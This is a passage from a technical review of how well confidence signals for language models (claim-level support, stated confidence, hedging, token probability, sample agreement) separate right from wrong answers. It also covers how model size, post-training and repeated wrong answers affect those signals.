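Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.8 isolates the false claim, but the average over the whole biography, 0.75, hides it. A biography with four true claims, supported by eight, seven, eight and seven samples, would also average 0.75. From the averages alone, the publisher's editors would have no reason to review one biography before the other, and they wouldn't know which sentence to check in the first.

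A system can estimate confidence in each claim without generating whole new answers. It can ask the model how confident it is in the claim. It can also turn the claim into a question, such as "Where did Marta Lind die?", ask it several times, and measure how much the replies agree. If it has access to token probabilities, it can multiply the probabilities of only the tokens that express the claim.

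### Which claim-level signal works best?

The researchers who developed functional entropy for code have also made a broad comparison on long answers. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, used 500 requests for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Llama 4 Maverick) wrote one answer to grade and ten more for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into about 25 claims each and labelled every claim by comparing it with the Wikipedia article. These are the AUROCs averaged over the five models:

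| Claim-level signal | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support from further answers | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Network of claims and answers | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Agreement on a question about the claim | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The network method links each claim to all the answers that support it, then scores the claim by how central it is in that network. It takes far more work than plain support and performs almost no better, even though the table uses the network method's best version for each model. Plain support was within 0.01 of the best score in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Using five further answers worked nearly as well as using ten.

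Vashurin and colleagues had argued that sampling can't work for single claims, because new answers may leave a claim out. Such omissions can cause errors. If Marta Lind's biography also said, correctly, that she kept bees, perhaps only two of the ten others would mention it, and this true claim would rank below the false one. A score that penalises only contradictions would avoid that mistake, but Bouchard and colleagues found that it worked worse than plain support for every model on both datasets. One likely reason is that other answers omit a model's invented details more often than they contradict them.

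Turning claims into questions failed for a different reason. A question can have several correct answers, so the replies can disagree even when all of them are right. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, the obvious question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. Farquhar and colleagues had better results with this approach when they used longer pieces, each containing several facts.

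The labels seem sound, since GPT-4o regraded a sample of the claims and agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of them. It agreed about as often when Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the answer itself. But the science and geography questions cover only subjects with very long Wikipedia articles. The study also leaves out token probabilities for single claims, so it doesn't show whether they could work as well as sampling.

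For whole biographies, the researchers correlated each signal with the share of correct claims. Average claim support had correlations of 0.56 to 0.73. Length-normalised sequence probability had correlations of 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models. Semantic entropy over whole biographies had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.47, perhaps because two long texts rarely entail each other in full, so grouping them by meaning finds little agreement. Scoring each biography by its least supported claim worked less well than averaging, but it may suit uses where one false claim does serious harm.

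Claim scores also let a system remove doubtful claims instead of sending the whole answer to a person. In biographies, keeping the better-supported half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. A model can then rewrite the answer from the claims that remain. Readers get a shorter text in which about one claim in ten is still wrong, and they can no longer see where the model was unsure.

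### When different answers are all good

Using agreement as a confidence signal assumes that correct answers resemble each other. But ten good summaries of a long report may stress different findings, and ten good stories from one prompt may have little in common. Low agreement then shows only that many different answers were acceptable. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) therefore treats stability, or how similar a model's summaries of the same text are, as separate from quality.

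An ambiguous request has a similar effect, because different samples may answer different readings of it. Models seldom ask which reading the user meant. *Why Don't You Know?* found that Gemma always answered ambiguous questions, and that Qwen and Llama very rarely asked for clarification.

*The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) collects several human responses to the same creative writing prompt to estimate how much variety is legitimate. A researcher can then check whether a model's responses vary more or less than people's. The human responses give a sensible baseline for the prompt, but this comparison doesn't show whether one story is better than another.

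In fiction, low token probabilities may indicate better writing, so using them to flag stories for revision might pick out some of the best ones. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) had models continue professionally written stories, then measured the same models' uncertainty on both their continuations and the originals. Uncertainty was consistently higher on the human text, and higher uncertainty was associated with higher quality scores, with diminishing returns at the extremes.

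*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) seems to find the opposite. It treats the story that readers preferred in each pair as the correct answer, and reports that expected correctness falls as token confidence falls. Both results can be true. A model may be better at predicting the next word of a well-liked story when it is confident, while the stories people like best still contain more words to which the model gave a low probability.

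## How do the results change from one model to another?

In translation, token entropy was a better signal than stated confidence for Aya23, but a worse one for Llama3-70B. Such differences could come from a model's size, its training or how it responds to a particular prompt. Two models from different developers usually differ in all of these, so the most informative studies change one thing within a single family of models.

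### Eighty models on one benchmark

Tao and colleagues tested 80 models, ranging from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro. They used a single prompt to instruct each model to give a short analysis, an answer, and a confidence from 0 to 100, and to hedge its wording wherever it was unsure. They took three confidence signals from each response: the geometric mean of its token probabilities, the stated number, and a hedging score. To get the hedging score, they removed the stated number and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate how sure the response sounded.

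Averaged over all the models, the hedging score did roughly 10% better than the next-best signal on both AUROC and calibration error. A model's calibration error was almost uncorrelated with its AUROC, especially for hedging.

The hedging score's lead over stated confidence numbers comes mostly from weak models. For Mistral 7B, the hedging score had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.495 for the stated number. But across 18 models that answered more than 75% of the questions correctly, the average AUROC was 0.744 for hedging and 0.746 for stated numbers.

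Tao and colleagues give a reason to discount the high scores of small models. These models often ignore the requested format or leave out any cue about their uncertainty, and the judge tends to rate such responses as uncertain. Many of these responses are also wrong, so the score partly reflects a failure to follow instructions. The judge's input also includes the question and the analysis, so poor reasoning may affect its ratings as well as hedging. The researchers checked the judge only in a small experiment with isolated hedging phrases.

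They also excluded responses without a readable answer or confidence, which made up 17% of responses on average and up to 5,000 of about 12,000 for the smallest Qwen3 model. Reasoning models often ran out of tokens before answering, probably on harder questions. Excluding those responses may be why Phi-4-reasoning appears to get 91.5% right, more than DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model (84.6%).

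### Size within one family

The main comparison left out methods that need several samples, partly because of their computing cost. A smaller test on Qwen3 included them. The table shows AUROCs for the post-trained models with reasoning off, where agreement is the share of ten further samples that match the graded answer:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated number | Hedging | Agreement |
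|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 25% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| 1.7 billion | 40% | 0.616 | 0.584 | 0.778 | 0.698 |
| 4 billion | 53% | 0.654 | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| 8 billion | 59% | 0.572 | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| 14 billion | 63% | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| 32 billion | 70% | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

Agreement improves the most with size. It trails hedging by 13 points in the smallest model and leads it by 11 in the largest. Tao and colleagues call the AUROC gain from sampling "relatively marginal", which is true on average but not for the larger models. Stated numbers improve up to 8 billion parameters and then level off, while hedging gets slightly worse. Token probability drops at 8 billion for no obvious reason.

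The larger models also make different mistakes, because they get more questions right. So even within a family, these results don't show how model size would affect the ranking of a fixed set of answers.

Model size matters less after targeted training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters gave high confidence to wrong answers more often than one with 1.5 billion. After training aimed at this problem, the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter models all had AUROCs of about 0.75.

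### Post-training and reasoning mode

Post-training is the training that turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant. Qwen3 is available before and after it, and the post-trained models can answer with or without reasoning. These are average AUROCs from the results of Tao and colleagues:

| Comparison | Version | Token probability | Stated number | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, six models | Before | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
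| | After | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning mode, eight models | Off | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| | On | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Tao and colleagues write that post-training improved both calibration and ranking for all three signals. Their tables support this for the confidence numbers that models state. For token probability, calibration error increased in all six models, though AUROC rose in five. The hedging score's AUROC barely changed.

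Tao and colleagues found that turning reasoning on raised the AUROC of token probability in all eight models, leaving hedging with the highest AUROC only in the smallest one. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that reasoning made the label's probability less useful, but the two results are compatible because Tao and colleagues average over the tokens of the whole response. Reasoning can also make agreement between answers weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the same Qwen3 family, Althoubi found that two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on, across all five benchmarks and both model sizes.

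Reasoning also changed which answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 59% to 84%, so part of the change in AUROC may come from which questions it still got wrong.

A multiple-choice format can also give models without reasoning training an advantage. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* found a few cases in which these models had higher AUROCs than their reasoning counterparts. They tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they chose the closest one. Those two confidence levels were enough to flag many errors, but free-text questions have no options for a model to check its answer against.

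### Quantization and mixture-of-experts models

Quantization stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. In the Qwen3 comparisons, it never changed the AUROC of any of the three single-response signals by more than 0.03. Differences this small are unlikely to affect the choice of signal.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of its parameters. With reasoning off, Qwen3-30B-A3B had higher AUROCs for stated numbers (0.733 against 0.689), hedging (0.748 against 0.705) and token probability (0.733 against 0.688), but Qwen3-32B had a higher AUROC for agreement (0.817 against 0.789). One pair of models isn't enough to show that the design caused any of these differences.

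### Why training should affect each signal

Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both teach a model to predict given text. Suppose the training text answers a certain kind of question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln p-0.4\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=0.6$. The best prediction therefore reproduces the uncertainty in the data. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own answers. If A is right 60% of the time and a right answer earns 1, the expected reward is

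$$0.6p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.2p$$

which is highest at $p=1$. Training usually stops before that point and often penalises large departures from the starting model, but it still pushes towards certainty. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes a related prediction: pre-trained models should be calibrated over the meanings of their answers if they can predict that distribution from the question, while reinforcement learning can break this calibration.

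A sharper distribution can still rank answers well. For example, a model might give its preferred answers to two questions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95, with one rival answer to each question. If training raises every probability to the fifth power and rescales, these become about 0.999 and 0.9999996, still in the same order. Before the change, ten samples would all give the preferred answer 11% of the time on the first question and 60% on the second. Afterwards, they would do so at least 99% of the time on both, so agreement among samples would barely distinguish the questions, though the exact probabilities still would.

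Post-training also changes how models write. Instruction-tuned models often start with words like "Certainly" or "Sure", so the probability of the first token may reflect conversational style. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested these models only in a chat format, so their results don't separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt format.

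Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward accurate statements of confidence, so a model's stated confidence can become less accurate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, while adding a reward for calibrated confidence improves it.

### Do models really become more certain and repetitive?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and reduced the variance from 0.006 to about 0.001.

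*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions about common misconceptions from models before and after post-training. A program grouped the answers by text overlap. All ten answers fell into one group on 1% of the questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the post-trained version. Semantic entropy is zero on those questions.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the training. In a family of models based on Mistral 7B, the share rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 4% after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. For Tulu-3, built on Llama 3.1 8B, the share was only 0.5% after all the training stages.

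How often a model appears to repeat its answers also depends on how repetition is measured. When entailment classifiers grouped Qwen3-14B's answers by meaning, all the answers fell into a single group for only 6% to 9% of the questions. Text overlap may therefore be counting standard phrasing as well as repeated answers. Longer answers also repeated less. On 50 questions, the share with a single group fell from 32% with a 40-token limit to 8% with a 200-token limit. Liu's before-and-after comparisons measure diversity, not AUROC, so they show how agreement could lose information but not how much ranking ability it lost.

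### The same model after three kinds of training

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured ranking before and after training. They gave Qwen3-4B supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation, using the same seven tasks each time. For the four classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled over the permitted labels. For the three question-answering tasks, including grade-school mathematics, it was a version of P(True) with "Yes" and "No". The table gives average AUROCs:

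| Tasks | Starting model | Supervised | Reinforcement | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.795 | 0.857 | 0.778 | 0.791 |
| Question answering | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.851 | 0.777 |
| All seven | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.785 |

In the table, reinforcement learning left the overall AUROC unchanged and lowered the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.135. These results don't support the abstract's claim that reinforcement learning, like preference training, "degraded confidence reliability". Preference training did lower the overall AUROC, but only because of the mathematics problems, where the AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average on the other six tasks stayed at about 0.81. The rejected answer for each mathematics problem was an empty string, an unusual choice that may have contributed to the drop.

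Supervised fine-tuning clearly helped, but the training data included examples of judging whether an answer was right. The gain on question answering therefore reflects direct training on that judgement, and ordinary instruction tuning may not have the same effect. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a first round.

The supervised model also gave operators more usable thresholds. Xie and colleagues had a system look up documents whenever confidence on a trivia question fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to 31% for the starting model and from 2% to 84% for the supervised one.

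### Training can move the useful part of a response

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in several ways on the same mathematics problems. They tried to predict whether the model's majority answer would be right from how concentrated its probabilities were at the first token of the response. The AUROC was 0.594 for the starting model but fell to 0.320 after reinforcement learning, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

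The same model's confidence became useful after the reasoning was complete. Accuracy rose from 57.4% when voting among all of its traces to 62.8% when voting among only the 10% with the highest average token confidence. The same filter lowered accuracy by about five points after supervised fine-tuning and after distillation, in which the model learns from a larger model's token probabilities. Most of the gain comes from two AIME sets with 30 problems each, so its size is uncertain. Still, a method tuned on one model's traces may fail on a model with different training, even if both started from the same model.

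Rewarding calibration doesn't guarantee better ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning that rewarded calibration improved it but lowered AUROC as training went on. The models tried few different confidence values for each question, which limited what they could learn. A round of supervised training beforehand doubled the number of different values they tried and improved all the measures.

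### Developers, generations and prompts

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, measured the stated confidence of 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Cacioli asked the models for an answer and a confidence number from 0 to 100, but not for their reasoning.

| Family | Models | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 0.777 | 0.708–0.806 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0.740 | 0.716–0.769 |
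| OpenAI | 5 | 0.695 | 0.582–0.800 |
| Google Gemini | 7 | 0.693 | 0.623–0.765 |
| Qwen | 4 | 0.669 | 0.621–0.745 |
| Google Gemma | 5 | 0.573 | 0.498–0.771 |

Anthropic's models did best on average, but several other families have a model that does about as well. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scored 0.793, although its flagship GPT-5.4 scored 0.649. Zhipu's only model, GLM-5, scored 0.697. The family averages can't isolate the effect of a developer's training methods, because the families contain different mixtures of sizes, generations and reasoning models.

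The prompt and benchmark can matter as much as the family. Both Cacioli and Tao and colleagues tested stated numbers from the four Gemma 3 models:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, short analysis first | MMLU, no request for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.513 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.616 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.678 | 0.505 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.718 | 0.565 |

Stated confidence improves steadily with model size when models are asked for a short analysis, but without one even the largest model is not far above chance. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored almost the same in both studies (0.776 and 0.769), perhaps because it reasons even when not asked to. These results suggest that the analysis matters, but the studies also used different benchmarks, so the data can't separate the two causes.

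The studies also disagree about the subjects in which confidence best separates correct from incorrect answers. Tao and colleagues found better ranking in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. In Cacioli's study, professional subjects such as law and medicine had the highest average AUROC (0.750), while formal reasoning and natural science had the lowest (0.655 and 0.662). A short analysis may help most on questions where the answer has to be worked out.

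A new generation can raise AUROC by becoming better at doubting its errors or by correcting its predecessor's confident errors. AUROC rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Cacioli looked at the 80 questions that Opus 4.1 got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Opus 4.5 answered 35% of them correctly and lowered its confidence on the rest by about eight points, so it was better at doubting its errors. AUROC also rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, but mainly because the newer model corrected 83% of its predecessor's confident errors. It remained very confident in most of those it still got wrong.

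Missing confidence ratings can also create a false difference between models. In the first version of the study, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.530. Cacioli then found that the software had inserted a confidence of 50 for 980 of the model's 1,500 responses because it couldn't read a number from them. The other 520 responses gave an AUROC of 0.800, though they aren't a random sample.

### Keeping, withdrawing and betting

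A more serious error affected the study that asked 20 models whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. Cacioli had reported that DeepSeek-R1's choices favored wrong answers over correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.031. Cacioli (2026) withdraws that result in *Screen Before You Interpret* because, in one part of the test, the software had recorded 71 of the model's 72 responses as refusals, marked them wrong, and filled in "keep" and "bet" by default.

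The corrected paper replaces the original, so the AUROCs first published for the other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer reliable either. The new version uses 452 two-option questions to test whether each model's decisions to keep or withdraw its answers can serve as a confidence signal. Fifteen models passed. DeepSeek-R1 failed because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers. It made only six errors, too few to show whether its withdrawals were related to correctness.

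The other four results were inconclusive. Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Qwen reasoning model kept 96% of their wrong answers, but made only 24 and 27 errors. Certifying that a model keeps nearly everything takes between 35 and 139 errors, which means that accurate models need long or difficult tests. For Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, the choice of which answers to keep showed no detectable relation to correctness.

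Models' results on the keep-or-withdraw test don't carry over to their stated confidence. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between the AUROCs from the two formats was 0.00. On MMLU, stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers well for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (AUROCs of 0.769 and 0.765), but three Gemma 3 models that had passed the keep-or-withdraw test scored between 0.498 and 0.565. The two formats also used different questions, so either the format or the questions could explain the lack of correlation.

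### Which recent models does the evidence cover?

The newest models in Cacioli's MMLU study, tested in March and April 2026, had AUROCs of 0.792 (Claude Opus 4.7), 0.649 (GPT-5.4) and 0.765 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) also tested GPT-5.5, but it answered all 108 questions correctly, so its AUROC can't be computed. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 on the same test, but it made only about six errors, too few for a useful comparison.

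None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. For the leading commercial models, they measure stated confidence and whether the model keeps or withdraws an answer. They compare token probability and agreement before and after training only in open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the same changes occur in much larger commercial models.

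## When does a model repeat the same wrong answer?

Agreement among samples shows how likely a model is to give an answer, so it can't reveal an error when the most likely answer is wrong. The error may come from a misconception in the training data or a plausible wrong option in the question, and post-training can make the model repeat it more often by reducing variation in its answers.

### Why more samples don't help

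Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.85 and the right answer with probability 0.15. A single sample is right 15% of the time, the majority of five samples 2.7%, and the majority of 15 samples 0.06%. As the number of samples grows, the share giving the wrong answer approaches 0.85. It usually falls between 0.75 and 0.95 with 50 samples, and between 0.83 and 0.87 with 1,000. A right answer with probability 0.85 would produce the same agreement, so agreement can't distinguish the two cases, however many samples are taken.

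Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from two small models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Majority voting was less likely than a single sample to give the right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on some of the other questions. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Qwen's result is more informative because Llama barely beats random guessing on this test.

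### An audit of 265,000 samples

Kaihua Ding's audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested agreement as a confidence signal on GPQA Diamond and AIME. In a graduate computer science course, 53 people wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 265,000 in total.

Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority ran from 0.20 to 0.59. These correlations look weaker than they are, because correctness has only two values. If the scores have no ties and $a$ is the share of correct majorities, then

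$$\rho=(2\,\text{AUROC}-1)\sqrt{3a(1-a)}$$

so even a perfect ranking gives a correlation of at most 0.87. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, computed AUROCs from the same data. They were 0.61 to 0.68 on GPQA and 0.74 to 0.85 on AIME, with the full GPT-4.1 model lowest on both.

The GPQA results show how this affects someone who trusts high agreement. Each entry is one person's 50 samples for one question.

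| Model | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong majorities, all entries | Wrong majorities, at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer on 77% of entries, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong, barely below its overall error rate. Requiring all samples to match helps only a little. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, all 50 of GPT-4.1's samples matched on about half of the entries, and 41% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

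On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who tested it. Some of these errors may come from faults in the benchmark, since Ding found that a minority of questions seemed ambiguous or mislabeled.

The data have other weaknesses. The students may have shared code, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the test with known versions, using 48 questions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini's (agreement of 0.89 against 0.82), although both models were right on 48% of the questions. The difference between the two models in how well agreement tracked correctness was too small to distinguish from noise. These models are also old, and none is a reasoning model.

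A smaller check on three Claude models used 48 GPQA questions with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majorities were wrong. The equivalent error rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%, and its rank correlation of 0.74 was higher than any in the main study. Ding couldn't control the temperature for the Claude models, so these results aren't directly comparable with the main study's. They do suggest that a developer's most self-consistent model isn't necessarily the one whose agreement is most informative.

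### Agreement on a letter or on one prompt

On multiple-choice questions, a model may repeat a letter partly because of its position. Ding put the options of 48 GPQA questions in two new random orders and drew 50 samples for each. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models avoided the letter D, regardless of which option it labeled.

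Accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. A bias against D can't easily explain the drop, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order. With so few questions, part of the drop may be noise.

A majority answer that looks stable when one prompt is sampled repeatedly can also change when the prompt changes. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of 50-sample sets that different students had drawn from GPT-4.1 mini for the same question. The two sets had different majority answers on 40% of the GPQA questions. Even when at least 98% of the answers in one set agreed, the other set had a different majority answer 17% of the time.

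Many errors persist when a question is reworded, though. Bahuguna reports tests of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, which the models answered correctly about 90% of the time. For 60% of their errors, the model's answers had at least 80% agreement across rewordings that kept the meaning. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

### When agreement still works

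Agreement ranked answers much better in Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, where its AUROC was above 0.9 for both Qwen3 models. How often a model is mostly wrong and how often its wrong answers match partly explain the difference. The table shows both rates for Qwen3-8B, counting a problem as mostly wrong if at most three of eight samples were right.

| Benchmark | Reasoning | Problems mostly wrong | Chance that two wrong answers match |
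|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Off | 11% | 0.38 |
| | On | 3% | 0.51 |
| AIME | Off | 80% | 0.14 |
| | On | 17% | 0.26 |
| GPQA Diamond | Off | 47% | 0.65 |
| | On | 34% | 0.77 |

Without reasoning, the model is mostly wrong on AIME, but its wrong answers vary, so low agreement is a sign that they are wrong. It is rarely mostly wrong on MATH-500. On GPQA, it is often wrong and its wrong answers usually match, which is the worst case for using agreement as a confidence signal. Reasoning makes the remaining wrong answers more alike, but the model is mostly wrong on fewer problems.

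Zhang and colleagues found further support for this explanation by simulating independent samples from a model with a fixed preference among the wrong answers to each question. For five open models, the simulation reproduced practically all the agreement in wrong majorities. For the GPT-4.1 models, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, where different prompts may have led the models to favour different wrong answers.

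### Do other signals catch repeated errors?

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested this directly. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same as the model's wrong greedy answer. They then measured how well each signal separated right answers from these repeated errors, and separately from all other errors. These are average AUROCs for four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions:

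| Signal | Repeated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Semantic entropy could not detect the repeated errors, because the researchers had selected wrong answers that did not vary. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes did vary. Sequence probability detected few of the repeated errors, and P(True) detected some, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.53 to 0.75 across models and datasets.

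Tan and colleagues also found that larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models made about as many repeated errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. However, the AUROC of agreement rose with model size in the Qwen3 family on MMLU-Pro, so agreement doesn't always rank answers worse in larger models.

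Token probabilities are no better at picking out a right answer that the majority has outvoted. Bahuguna measured the gap in log probability between the option letter that Qwen2.5-7B wrote and the best alternative. The reasoning had already determined the answer before the model wrote the letter, so even samples that contradicted the majority had a typical gap of at least 20 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. Among samples for the same question, right ones were no more likely than wrong ones to have a large gap.

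There is less evidence about stated confidence, because Tan and colleagues didn't test it. Ding compared it with agreement and P(True) on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini:

| Signal | Questions scored | Rank correlation with correctness | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Stated confidence has the best AURC, but only on the 39 questions where a program could read the number, and those questions may have been easier. The differences between the three correlations are smaller than the uncertainty in each. On AIME, the program could read a stated number for only three of 50 questions. The comparison also covers all errors, so it can't show whether stated confidence identifies the repeated ones.

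Adding stated confidence to agreement improved the ranking in the reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested, but their test didn't isolate repeated errors.

### Adding a probe to entropy

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips and colleagues tried to catch confident errors by training a probe on the model's hidden state just before it answers. A simple classifier then combined the probe's score with semantic entropy. Many of Qwen3-4B's trivia answers had zero entropy, and the probe often marked the wrong ones among these as risky.

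Whether the probe helps depends on the model. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The paper describes the AUROC gains from adding the probe as consistent across its three datasets. That is truer of sequence probability than of semantic entropy, where adding the probe raised AUROC in only five of 12 model-dataset pairs. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

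The pattern is clearer in excess AURC, which gives more weight to confident errors. Adding the probe to semantic entropy improved this measure on all three datasets for Qwen and Gemma, on one for Ministral and on none for Llama. Ministral improved on the biomedical questions, where semantic entropy alone had not reduced the error rate to 15% at a useful coverage. On those questions, the combination lowered the error rate among the most confident answers, although its overall AUROC was slightly worse.

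### Errors that different models share

A second model may not catch a repeated error, because it may have learned the same misconception. Ding looked at 46 GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models had all answered. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on ten of those 14 (71%). Their preferences for certain answer letters would have produced a match only 38% of the time. All four models were wrong on six questions.

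That check used small samples, but larger studies had similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The weaker models' votes could account for part of that gap.

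For numerical estimates, a formula shows how little extra answers can add. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of $r$, averaging $N$ of them reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured these correlations on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The correlation was 0.91 between samples from one model and 0.59 between different models. Thirty samples from one model therefore give about as much information as 1.1 independent estimates, and one sample from each of 30 models would give about as much as 1.7.

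Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's repeated errors were also repeated errors for Llama 3.1 70B. This seems to contradict the other studies, but those studies count matches only when both models are wrong, while the 9.6% figure includes questions that the much larger Llama model answered correctly. Tan and colleagues' questions also had free-text answers, which leave more room for different mistakes.

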